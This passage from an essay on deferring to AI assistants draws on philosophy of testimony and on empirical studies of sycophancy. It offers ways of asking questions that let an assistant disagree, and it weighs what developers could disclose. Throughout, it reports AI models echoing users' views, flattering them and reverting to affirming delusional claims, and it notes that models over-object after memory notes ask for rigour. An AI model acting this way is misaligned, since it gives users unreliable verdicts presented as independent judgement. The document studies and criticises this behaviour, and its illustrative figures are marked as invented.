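Elizabeth Fricker is more cautious in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006). She argues that a hearer may properly take someone's word when she recognises that the speaker is better placed to judge the matter. The speaker may have years of training, or may just be sitting where he can see out of the window. Refusing to defer in such cases can be irrational. But the hearer still has to judge who is trustworthy about what, and she can withdraw her trust. The essay writer might recognise that an assistant knows the literature far better than she does, but have no such reason to think it better placed to judge whether the friend with the garden has a complaint.

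### Believing something and understanding why it is true

All three philosophers are mainly concerned with getting beliefs right. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) asks what a novice could gain by thinking about a question that reliable experts have already answered. He contrasts thinking for oneself with mere deference, which is taking someone's word without ever considering the reasons. Someone who thinks for themselves can still get a great deal of help from other people, who can supply the reasons and teach them how to assess them.

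His main answer is understanding, which involves grasping how the reasons support a conclusion. In his example, a logic student called Dana believes her professor that a certain rule never leads from truth to falsehood. Her belief is already true and justified, and even counts as knowledge. She later works through the rule again and sees for herself why it holds. The professor could help her reach this understanding but could not simply give it to her. Zagzebski agrees in the case of morality. She thinks people can take moral beliefs from an authority, but not moral understanding.

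Understanding also helps people respond to new evidence. Matheson describes Bill, who believes on a reliable source's word that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that certain studies were badly flawed. He doesn't know whether his source relied on those studies, so he can't tell whether to change his mind. If he had looked at the reasons himself, he could have worked out whether the flaws affected his belief.

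The essay writer faces the same difficulty if she accepts, on a reliable assistant's word, that her first premise is false. Suppose she also planned to argue that ignoring a dead person's wishes about their funeral is never wrong, because it harms nobody. The garden example casts doubt on this argument too, since it suggests that people can wrong someone without harming them. She can see this if she understands the example, but if she only knows that the assistant rejected her premise, she may repeat the mistake.

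Thinking can be worthwhile even when it doesn't produce an answer. Another of Matheson's examples is Pam, a philosophy student who spends a summer reading about what makes someone the same person over time. She comes to favour a psychological theory, but she knows philosophers are deeply divided, so Matheson thinks she isn't justified in believing it. She still understands the debate much better than before, including the main objections to each side, and she may have a better sense of her own limits.

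In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that understanding an opinion requires knowing the case against it. Someone who can't answer the opposing arguments, or doesn't even know them, has no ground for preferring either opinion. Mill thought it wasn't enough to hear those arguments from teachers who reject them, and wanted people to hear them from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to say for the wrong side. By his standard, the essay writer doesn't fully understand even her own argument until she has faced the best case for keeping promises to the dead.

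Her understanding matters to other people too. Tanesini argues that intellectual autonomy matters because a person must be answerable for at least some of their beliefs to serve as an informant for others. If a friend asks the essay writer why the dead have no claim on us, and she can only report that an assistant found the argument convincing, the friend learns little.

Frequent deference may also weaken the ability to reason. Covaci (2019) argues that repeatedly deferring about moral questions is bad to the extent that it replaces deliberation, because people then neither exercise nor develop their capacity for it. This harm would occur even if every answer were right. But a single act of deference does very little harm, so the argument supports keeping up some practice rather than refusing all help.

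Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, argues that an autonomous person must rely on other people and on technology for knowledge, up to the point where they would lose the capacity to direct their own thinking. Someone who never trusted others and avoided all influence would be independent, but would miss too much to count as intellectually virtuous. At the other extreme, someone could learn a lot from others and still be unable to decide what to look into next. The essay writer may be close to Carter's limit if she can't say what the next paragraph should argue until the assistant suggests something.

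### Deferring to one's own opinion

All of these positions treat deference as an exchange in which a person gives up some independence, and perhaps some understanding, for the opinion of someone better informed. A person who defers to a sycophantic assistant can give these up without getting a better-informed opinion. When the essay writer says what she thinks and the assistant endorses it, she seems to have consulted an authority, but she has consulted only her own earlier opinion to the extent that the assistant was echoing her.

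Hardwig thinks a chain of people relying on one another is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Here the chain goes from the writer to the assistant and back to the writer. Hardwig also thinks the expert should decide whether a layperson's objection is any good. If the assistant concedes whenever the writer objects, she is making that decision herself, but she may believe that an expert made it.

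Pre-emption goes wrong in a different way. Suppose again that the user answers 60% of certain yes-or-no questions correctly, and that the assistant would answer 85% correctly on the merits, with mistakes unrelated to hers. It echoes her 60% of the time and otherwise answers on the merits. If she states her view and then adopts whatever the assistant says, she will be right 70% of the time (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 85%). That is better than relying on herself, so the assistant passes Zagzebski's test. But she would be right 85% of the time if it never echoed her. If it always echoed her, she would be right 60% of the time, the same as without the assistant.

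She would also have discarded her own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that pre-emption is especially problematic when a person already shares the authority's belief, perhaps for the same reasons. This is usually the case with a sycophantic assistant. The essay writer began with two premises she could examine. If she follows the rule strictly, her only remaining reason is that the assistant agrees with her.

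Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* adds a condition called content-independence, which requires that a person's reason for adopting an authority's belief not depend on what the belief is. If the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had reason to believe the opposite. This makes sense for a doctor whose opinion depends on the patient's symptoms, but it has an absurd result for an assistant that echoes its user. If a writer who argued that promises to the dead do not bind us had instead argued that they do, the assistant would have endorsed that view, and she would have had an equally good reason to believe it.

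Fricker's emphasis on oversight offers some protection, since a writer who knows about sycophancy can recognise that a reply echoing her view comes from a source no better placed than she is. But people can't keep questioning everything they rely on. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that one important kind of trust is relying on something without continuing to ask whether it is reliable. A climber trusts a rope this way, and most people trust the ground. Nguyen thinks people need this kind of trust because their minds are limited. He also thinks it lets them treat outside things almost as parts of themselves, which leaves them vulnerable when those things fail.

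A sycophantic assistant is especially risky once it has become part of someone's thinking in this way. The writer may come to treat its agreement much as she treats her own sense that an argument works. Her own doubts might have made her recheck her premises, but an assistant that matches her stance will seldom raise new doubts. She could reasonably stop checking whether it formats references correctly, but keep questioning whether its approval is any evidence that her argument is sound.

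### What delegation does to people's thinking

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on AI with the dependence on experts that Hardwig described, and warns that poorly designed systems could make people less skilled. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots wear down users' judgement by giving single, authoritative-sounding answers. Both papers mainly offer arguments, but surveys and experiments have begun to measure these effects.

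Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's own descriptions of their thinking and can't show whether confidence caused the difference. Thinking less about a task that the AI does well may also be sensible.

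Experiments give better evidence about skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers. They did even better on the practice problems, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. The effect on exam results therefore depended on how students used the model.

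Adults learning a professional skill had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%, and the assistant didn't make them significantly faster. Programmers who asked it to explain ideas tended to score higher than those who had it write their code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning from the start.

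Shaw and Nave (2026) studied deference more directly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when they had made errors.

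These experiments measured the effects of delegation. Shaw and Nave decided in advance when their assistant would be wrong, regardless of what participants thought, and the students and programmers mostly wanted solutions, not feedback on their own ideas. The programming experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement, because students relied equally on both chatbots but did worse with the sycophantic one.

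Delegation and agreement can harm different people. Suppose 100 people face a yes-or-no question that 50 of them would answer correctly alone. An assistant that gives everyone the same wrong answer harms some of those 50 by talking them out of the right one. An assistant that echoes each person's answer leaves those 50 correct, but makes the other 50 more confident in a wrong answer it should have corrected. The group's average score could then stay the same, so a study that measured only accuracy might find no damage.

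Having an assistant write one's arguments and hearing only praise for one's own may also weaken different skills. People who delegate the writing get less practice at constructing arguments, while those who write their own and hear only praise still get that practice but seldom have to answer an objection. Perry argues that a user whose AI always agrees loses the benefits of disagreement for their thinking, and lists "challenge atrophy" among the resulting harms. This is plausible, but the experiments above didn't test it. Researchers could do so by having people develop their own arguments for several weeks with either an agreeable or a critical assistant, then measuring how well they answer unfamiliar objections alone.

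### Whether it is wasteful or elitist to ask for more thinking

Thinking for oneself takes time and often produces worse answers than asking. Matheson gives the example of Stan, who hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would still lead the National Hockey League in points if he had never scored a goal. Stan could check by going through decades of match records, but he would waste his time and might well miscount. Similarly, an amateur baker who wants a perfect dessert should let Martha Stewart make it if she offers. An essay writer with a job and two children could fairly ask why she should spend a weekend on an objection that an assistant could explain in a minute.

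The ideal can also seem elitist, since people with more education and free time can live up to it more easily. *Against intellectual autonomy* (2023) proposes replacing it with "intellectual interdependence", which recognises how deeply people rely on each other without suggesting that anyone should be servile. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy keep the word "autonomy" but argue that any autonomy worth having requires depending on other people and technology.

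Matheson accepts much of the complaint about waste. He thinks deferring to experts is still the best way to find answers, and that people should defer even on questions they also think through themselves. He doesn't expect anyone to think everything through. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, his example of autonomy gone wrong is the Maverick, a character who refuses to take anyone's word for anything. Insisting on checking can also wrong someone. For example, demanding proof from a partner who says they have fed the dogs shows an unreasonable lack of trust.

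According to Everett, believing whatever is most probable, given everything we know about other people's opinions, tends to make us more accurate in the short term, but forming beliefs only from the arguments and direct evidence may serve individuals and groups better in the long term. This suggests that people should think independently about the subjects they expect to return to, where they have time to benefit from it. The essay writer has good reason to think hard about promises if she plans to write more philosophy, while Stan has no reason to count Gretzky's assists again.

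Mill considered a version of the elitism objection, according to which ordinary people can leave objections to their beliefs for philosophers and theologians to answer. He replied that even people who do this need some assurance that someone has answered the objections, and nobody can answer an objection that no one is free to raise. A sycophantic assistant doesn't give that assurance, because its users can't tell whether it found no serious objection or found one and left it out.

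The charge of elitism is also a reason to object to sycophancy. A professor can show a draft to colleagues who enjoy finding mistakes. Someone who studies alone may have only an AI assistant, so she loses more when it won't criticise her work. She shouldn't have to make up the whole difference with extra effort, but until assistants improve, a little independent thought protects her more than it protects the professor.

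### Choosing by role

The user can decide how much thinking to leave to an assistant by asking whether she needs only the answer or also wants to understand it, and whether her own view could have influenced the reply. The table applies both questions to the essay on promises.

| | Tasks in the essay | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Formatting references, correcting spelling, translating a passage unrelated to her thesis | Uses the result and checks a sample |
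| Check | Reports of what a philosopher argued, lists of relevant authors, claims that the conclusion follows from the premises | Compares the reply with the original text, or works through the step |
| Think through first | Whether the premises are true, what the best objection is, whether the essay succeeds | Writes down her own answer and reasons before asking |

Lists of authors need checking because, once she has told an assistant her thesis, it may leave out her opponents, even if every name it gives is correct. She could compare its list with an encyclopedia article or the bibliography of a book that takes the other side. Logical steps are easier to check, because she can often do it herself once the assistant has set them out. In her essay, the conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

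Matheson thinks people can consult experts either before or after thinking for themselves, since they can gain understanding both ways. With a sycophantic assistant, thinking first has an advantage. If the writer has noted that her first premise is the weaker one, and the assistant praises both, she can see that it either missed the weakness or didn't mention it. Without the note, she would have nothing to compare the praise with. She doesn't need to show the assistant her note, and doing so would give it a view to echo.

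Before asking the AI, a user needs only a few sentences of her own reasoning to compare with its reply, and she doesn't have to reach a conclusion. Hardwig warns patients facing conflicting medical opinions against reading up on the problem and then diagnosing themselves, and the same applies to any subject in which a beginner's judgement is poor. If she disagrees with the reply on a subject like medicine or tax law, she should take the disagreement to a qualified person instead of settling it in her own favour.

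Whether to do a task oneself can depend on its purpose. A journalist who needs one accurate paragraph about the ethics of promising can have an assistant summarise the debate, then check the summary against a reference work. A philosophy student should attempt the same summary herself, because her course is meant to teach her how to write one.

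## Asking so that an assistant can disagree

The way a user asks about her own argument affects how much the reply is worth. Suppose she wants her town council to make the buses free. Her draft says that another town scrapped its fares, that bus journeys there rose by a third, and that free buses therefore get people out of their cars. Six steps make it easier for an assistant to tell her if this argument fails:

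1. Write down her own view and how confident she is.
2. Put the matter as a question, not as an assertion.
3. Leave out whose argument it is.
4. Ask for the strongest case on each side, in separate conversations.
5. Ask what evidence would change the verdict.
6. Check the decisive claims outside the conversation.

The evidence is best for the second step. For some of the others it is indirect.

### A private note, then a question

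Her note should give separate figures for her confidence in the argument and in its conclusion, because an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. She might be 70% confident that her argument works and 60% confident that free buses reduce driving. She can then see how much a reply changed her confidence and ask whether the change was justified. A vague note, such as "fairly happy with this", will seem to fit whatever she thinks afterwards.

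The main study of questions and assertions is *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model turned each question into ten assertions, five affirming the claim and five denying it. Some were plain statements, and others began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "The user believes" or "The user is convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 questions and assertions ten times, and two AI graders scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

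Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and the paper reports a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and assertions. In its statistical model, the odds of a reply scoring above any given mark were about 34 times as high for assertions as for questions. For example, if 30% of replies to assertions passed some mark, only about 1% of replies to questions would. Most of the sycophancy was mild, with a median score of 1.

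Sycophancy scores also rose with the user's apparent certainty. They were lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs, and highest for convictions. Adding "I believe" to sound modest may therefore draw a more sycophantic reply than stating the claim flatly.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the assertions. The table converts their results into odds, where 1 would mean no improvement.

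| What happened to the assertion | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| The model had to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered the question | 0.38 |
| One model rewrote it, and another answered | 0.19 |

The last remedy probably worked best because the model that answered never saw the assertion. A user who writes the question herself gets the same advantage without a second model.

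However, part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the graders looked for replies that agreed too much or avoided disagreeing, and a reply to a neutral question has no stated view to agree with. The questions had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show that asking makes replies more accurate. It also used single, artificial messages, and real conversations may go differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) raises a more general worry that researchers typically score sycophancy with automated judges they have never validated against human perception. Still, users lose nothing by asking a question.

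A question can also reveal her opinion. The title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a paper on tag questions in 106 language models, is a question that already contains a verdict. "Don't free buses get people out of their cars?" also reveals the answer she expects. She would do better to ask what happens to car traffic when towns make buses free.

### Whose argument it is

In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score by only about a fifth, less than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. This is a weak test of hiding authorship, because "the user" is still the person the assistant is answering. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than when it came from the user, which is better evidence for leaving oneself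 out of the prompt.

She could write that someone has sent this argument to a town council. Attributing it to a transport economist would be a mistake, because the same models deferred most to sources that seemed credible. If memory is switched on, the assistant may also recognise the argument from an earlier conversation.

### A case for each side

If a user asks for both cases in one conversation, the first may influence the second. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users press delusional claims on Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. During the conversations, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when Luthra presented those claims on their own, so they were able to see what was wrong. Luthra suspects the models were following their own earlier replies, which would fit the chat logs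 in which a chatbot's past messages were the strongest influence on its next ones. The samples were small, and that explanation is untested.

Even in separate conversations, a capable assistant can write a persuasive page for free buses and another against them, so the persuasiveness of either page is almost no evidence that it's true. She has to compare what the two pages contain. If the page against free buses includes the claim that the new passengers used to walk, and the page for them leaves out how those passengers used to travel, she has found the point her argument depends on.

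### Evidence that would change the verdict

Many people test an answer by asking "are you sure?", which gives the assistant nothing new to consider. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that this question alone made models change 46% of their answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. Asking what evidence would change the assistant's verdict is more useful, because the user can then look for that evidence. In a discussion about a change to public transport, it might be traffic counts from before and after the change, or a survey asking passengers how they travelled before.

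An assistant can name a fair test and then ignore the result, or name evidence that nobody could ever collect. She can check for the first problem by bringing back a result, but how she presents it matters. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models evidence against their wrong answers. On average, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of those answers when the evidence came as a reference note, and between 40% and 56% when the same text began with "I think". She should therefore quote the traffic survey and name its source instead of summarising it as her own opinion. Larger models may be less sensitive to this difference.

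The last step is to check the claims the argument depends on. Her argument holds only if bus journeys in the other town rose by a third and former drivers made a good share of the new ones. She can look for both in the transport authority's figures. Asking a second assistant is a poor substitute, and so is reading only the sources the first one recommended, because it may have picked them to suit her.

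### Telling an assistant to be critical

Telling an assistant to be more critical is an obvious shortcut, and some instructions work for a while. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's group, which ran the experiments on quarrels, could make a model more critical by telling it to begin its output with "wait a minute". The report gives no figure for the effect, and a more critical model isn't necessarily more accurate.

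Luthra found that the effect of an instruction can wear off. When told to be honest on the fourth turn of a conversation, the model explicitly disagreed. But once the simulated user returned to the original theme, the model drifted back to affirming the user's claims within a few turns. Telling it that its replies had made the user more confident worked no better. A user who relies on an instruction may therefore need to repeat it or start a new conversation.

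Telling an assistant not to defer to users can also make it stubborn. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave leading models this instruction, larger drops in deference to users tended to come with larger drops in willingness to follow reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87. Training can have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, and on one fact-checking dataset it gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown evidence. In both studies, the models became less likely to change their answers without getting better at distinguishing when they should.

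### Criticism on request

An assistant told to object will find fault with good arguments as well as bad ones. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of this in five Claude models that could save notes about what a user wanted. In one conversation, the user described a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. In a new conversation, each model assessed 40 sound arguments. Without such notes, no model claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of the arguments. With them, four of the five claimed to find flaws in 46% to 65%.

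These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an objection as evidence of a flaw. Without notes, Claude Fable 5 objected to 4% of the sound arguments and caught the fallacy in 81% of a separate set of flawed ones, so the ratio was at least 0.81 / 0.04, or about 20 to 1. With notes, it objected to 54% of the sound arguments, so even if it caught every flawed one, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.54, or about 1.9 to 1. The user in this experiment had asked for rigour in an earlier conversation, and a direct order to find faults would probably weaken its objections as evidence at least as much.

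An assistant's unprompted objection can be very strong evidence of a flaw. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a flawed premise. The models pointed out a problem in 49.45% of the flawed requests and 0.55% of the matching sound ones, so an objection was about 90 times as likely when the request was flawed. Silence was weak evidence that a request was sound, since it was only about twice as likely for sound requests as for flawed ones. Flaws in an essay are often subtler than a faulty premise in a request, so neither ratio will apply exactly to essays.

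Asking for criticism is still a good way to collect possible objections, as long as the user judges each one by its content. If an assistant is asked to find serious faults and reports none, that is also better evidence for the argument than ordinary praise.

A request for stricter feedback can affect later conversations, though. About 92% of the memory notes that Liang and colleagues collected after complaints about lenient feedback contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. Asking for kindness after a painful event made later judgments more lenient. All five models preferred the weaker of two poems more often when it was the user's, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Either request is safer with memory switched off.

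People respond differently to criticism that someone was assigned to give than to sincere criticism. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. A third argued for a high one, seemingly either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical in both conditions, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed.

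*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for their original view. In a follow-up, the researchers compared the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Sincere dissent did better than role-playing, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned position. Charlan Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

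A devil's advocate can still be much better than no dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Schwenk which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. This is compatible with Nemeth's result, because Nemeth compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, while Schwenk compared it with no dissent.

An assistant may have no sincere opinions, but it still matters whether the user requested an objection. A person's sincere dissent is evidence that someone considered the question and reached the opposite conclusion. An assistant's unrequested objection is also evidence against an argument, because the assistant would probably not have objected if the argument had been sound. A requested objection doesn't provide this evidence, but its reasoning may be just as good. The danger is that the user dismisses it as an exercise and ends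 up more confident than before.

### Having the assistant ask the questions

An assistant can also help by asking a question instead of giving a verdict. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of whether the reasoning was valid, and some got the same information as a question. The questions helped people spot flawed statements better than the explanations did, even though the explanations were always correct.

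That AI's questions pointed to the flaws because it already had information about them. An assistant that lacks that information, or that tends to side with the user, may ask only questions she can answer easily. But if she tells it to ask what a sceptical councillor would ask, and not to comment on her answers, it can't give her false comfort by conceding each point as she makes it. A question she can't answer, such as how many of the new passengers own cars, exposes a gap in her argument regardless of why the assistant asked it.

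### Illustration: one argument, submitted two ways

The replies and rates in this example are invented. The user first submits her draft in a way that invites agreement, writing that she is convinced by the argument, is presenting it to the council on Tuesday, and would like help with the wording. The assistant calls the figures compelling and tightens her opening paragraph.

In a new conversation, she writes that someone has sent this argument to a town council and asks whether the figures support the conclusion. The assistant answers that the figures show that bus journeys rose, but not that car journeys fell, because the new passengers may previously have walked, cycled or stayed at home.

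Suppose she roughly knows how often the assistant approves of sound arguments and how often it approves of flawed ones, for each way of asking. The table adds a third way, telling it to find faults, and starts from the 70% confidence she wrote down for the argument.

| How she asks | Approves of a sound argument | Approves of a flawed argument | Her confidence after approval | Her confidence after an objection |
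|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeably | 95% | 75% | 75% | 32% |
| Neutrally | 85% | 30% | 87% | 33% |
| Telling it to find faults | 45% | 5% | 95% | 57% |

The first reply improves her wording, but it should raise her confidence only from 70% to 75%, because the assistant would have approved of most flawed arguments too. The second reply alone should lower her confidence to 33%. She may well like that reply less, just as people in the experiments liked the objective assistant less. She shouldn't settle midway between the two replies, because the assistant was likely to approve whether or not the argument worked. If it had raised the same objection only after she told it to find faults, the mere fact that it objected should have lowered her confidence no further than 57%.

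These figures apply only while she is taking the assistant's word. Once she rereads her draft and sees that it contains no evidence about cars, her confidence that the argument works as written should drop almost to zero. Her confidence that free buses reduce driving should fall much less. A claim can be true even if an argument for it fails, so she should go back to roughly what she believed before she read about the other town, perhaps 50%.

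She then looks up the other town's traffic counts. If car traffic fell after that town abolished fares, and didn't fall in similar towns that kept them, she has a better argument than the one the assistant helped her polish. If traffic stayed the same, she learns before Tuesday that the counts don't support her argument.

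## What an assistant's maker would have to disclose

Developers know far more than users about how they trained an assistant and how it behaves, but publishing more of this information may not earn users' trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that people need more information. In Britain, people reported less trust in institutions during the same years that institutions published more about themselves. O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and check that source's reliability in some way. More information doesn't help them do this if they can't check it.

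The sensible aim is to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of people who plainly trusted too much when they handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that zoos do more harm than good, and it agrees. Questioning a source directly, as O'Neill recommends, works badly here. If the user asks whether the assistant agreed only because of what she said, the same tendency to please her can affect its answer. She needs evidence from outside the conversation, and a developer could offer five kinds. Each is useful if it helps her estimate how much the assistant's verdict depended on her stance.

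| Disclosure | What the user learns | Can she estimate how far the answer depended on her stance? |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | The assistant sometimes agrees too readily | No |
| Notice on the particular answer | What the assistant would have concluded for someone with the opposite view | Yes, for that answer |
| Measurements by type of use | How often it agrees with right and wrong users on similar tasks | Roughly |
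| Training aims and rewards | What the developer encouraged | Only the likely direction |
| Independent audit | Whether to believe the developer's figures | Only if the figures are of the right kind |

### General warnings

Suppose the developer prints a line under every conversation warning that the assistant may agree too readily. As in the fasting example, suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time when it isn't echoing the user. If the warning leaves the zoo critic with no idea of the assistant's sycophancy rate π, she might average over all possible values and use 0.5. If she starts at even odds, the assistant's agreement should then raise her credence to 0.60. If π is really 0.1, the right figure is about 0.75, so the warning has led her to trust the assistant too little. If π is 0.9, the right figure is about 0.52, and she trusts it too much.

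A warning still helps. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who knew about sycophancy spiraled much less often. Real users, though, have only a general suspicion of sycophancy. Eugene Torres, an accountant mentioned in the paper, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

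Karnatak and colleagues want a system to explain what the user should do about a particular limitation. They do not count a generic disclaimer as communicating the limits of the system's competence. By that standard, advising users to ask again without stating their own view would be more useful than warning them that answers may be sycophantic.

### What people do when they notice

Warning users about sycophancy helps only if people who recognise it discount it. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, tested this with 100 people who answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever answer they proposed. They had to consult the model on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of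 the 50 with the sycophantic version.

Sixteen of those 29 never saw the correct answers during the task. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 reported that the model's responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 explained that the model tended to agree with them. Although they seem to have followed a source they knew to be bad, this may show little about trust, because following a model that repeats your own answer just means keeping your answer. Carro acknowledges that the model's agreement was highly exaggerated, which made it easy to notice.

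People may find quiet agreement more convincing than open flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions argued for the participant's side once they had identified it, and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one version praised the participant warmly and the other kept a neutral tone. The table shows participants' ratings of each version's authenticity, from 1 to 7.

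| | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Many participants became suspicious when the assistant combined agreement with praise, and one compared it to a "yes man". Participants found an assistant that agreed in a neutral tone more authentic than a balanced one, and therefore trusted it more. One participant in the neutral-tone group doubted that the assistant agreed because of its programming, and wrote, "I think I was making good points".

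Participants were also poor at telling whether an assistant was adapting to them. On a seven-point scale of how much the assistant adjusted to their views, they rated the versions that took their side 4.58 on average and the balanced versions 4.01. Flattery is one of the few signs of adapting that users notice, so a developer that removes the flattery but leaves the agreement may make an assistant more trusted without making it more reliable.

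Other people notice the manipulation and don't mind it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) showed 34 adults under 30 eleven pairs of replies, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 cases and still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of them. For excessive flattery, they preferred it in 8 of the 25 cases where they recognised it. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". These shares are rough because the paper's counts of who recognised what are inconsistent. Most of the eleven kinds of manipulation also had nothing to do with agreement.

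People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were not consistently better at recognising manipulation, so general education about AI may not help much. Some participants thought disclaimers blurred responsibility, and one felt that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area" even though the company controlled the design.

### A notice on the particular answer

One interview suggests that showing users an alternative reply could be a more useful kind of disclosure. The participant read a scenario in which a user says they have stopped taking their medication and are on a spiritual path, and the assistant congratulates them. She found this reply heart-warming. After reading a neutral reply that recommended seeing a healthcare provider, she began to wonder whether stopping might be a mistake, and felt that the first reply had deceived her. This was only one person's reaction.

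A developer could build such comparisons into its assistant. When the zoo critic asks for a verdict, the assistant could also answer a version of her message that takes the opposite view, and show her that answer. She might learn that it would have told a defender of zoos that conservation justifies keeping them. Sun and Wang similarly recommend that assistants clearly signal when they adapt to a user's preferences, although they didn't test such a signal.

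The gain could be large. With π at 0.6, agreement alone should raise the zoo critic's credence only from 0.50 to 0.575, because she can't tell whether the assistant judged the question on its merits or echoed her. Suppose that whenever the assistant would echo her, it would also echo someone with the opposite view, and that otherwise it gives both of them the same verdict on the merits. If the notice shows the same verdict for both, the assistant judged the question on its merits and her credence should rise to 0.80. If the verdict changes, the assistant was echoing her and her credence should stay at 0.50.

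The comparison has to come from a second run of the system. If the assistant instead predicted what it would have told someone else, the prediction might be wrong or might also be biased toward pleasing the user. As in a user's own tests, the system would need several runs on close questions and would have to exclude memories that reveal the user's opinion. The reasons could change even if the verdict doesn't, so a good notice would list any important consideration that appeared in only one version.

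These disclosures take more computing, and few people want a notice on a simple factual answer, such as the boiling point of ethanol. Running the comparison only when the user presses a button would avoid most of the extra computing. But users who don't suspect that the assistant's verdict shifts toward their opinion have little reason to press it, so the system might show the comparison automatically when someone asks for a judgement of their own work.

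### Measurements for different uses

Published measurements can help a user before she asks the assistant anything, but she needs separate figures for different uses. Botas and colleagues' Pander Score, for example, rose sharply when users assigned tasks instead of discussing a claim. O'Neill makes a similar point about opinion polls. A parent might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, and a single rating for teachers would hide that difference.

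In an invented example, an assistant agrees with 90% of users who are right about a factual question and 30% of those who are wrong, so it is 3 times as likely to agree with a user who is right. When judging essays, it approves of 95% of sound arguments and 76% of flawed ones, a ratio of only 1.25. If the developer pooled equal numbers of factual and essay cases, it would report rates of 92.5% and 53%, a ratio of about 1.75. A user who relied on that ratio would trust the assistant's agreement too little on facts and too much on essays.

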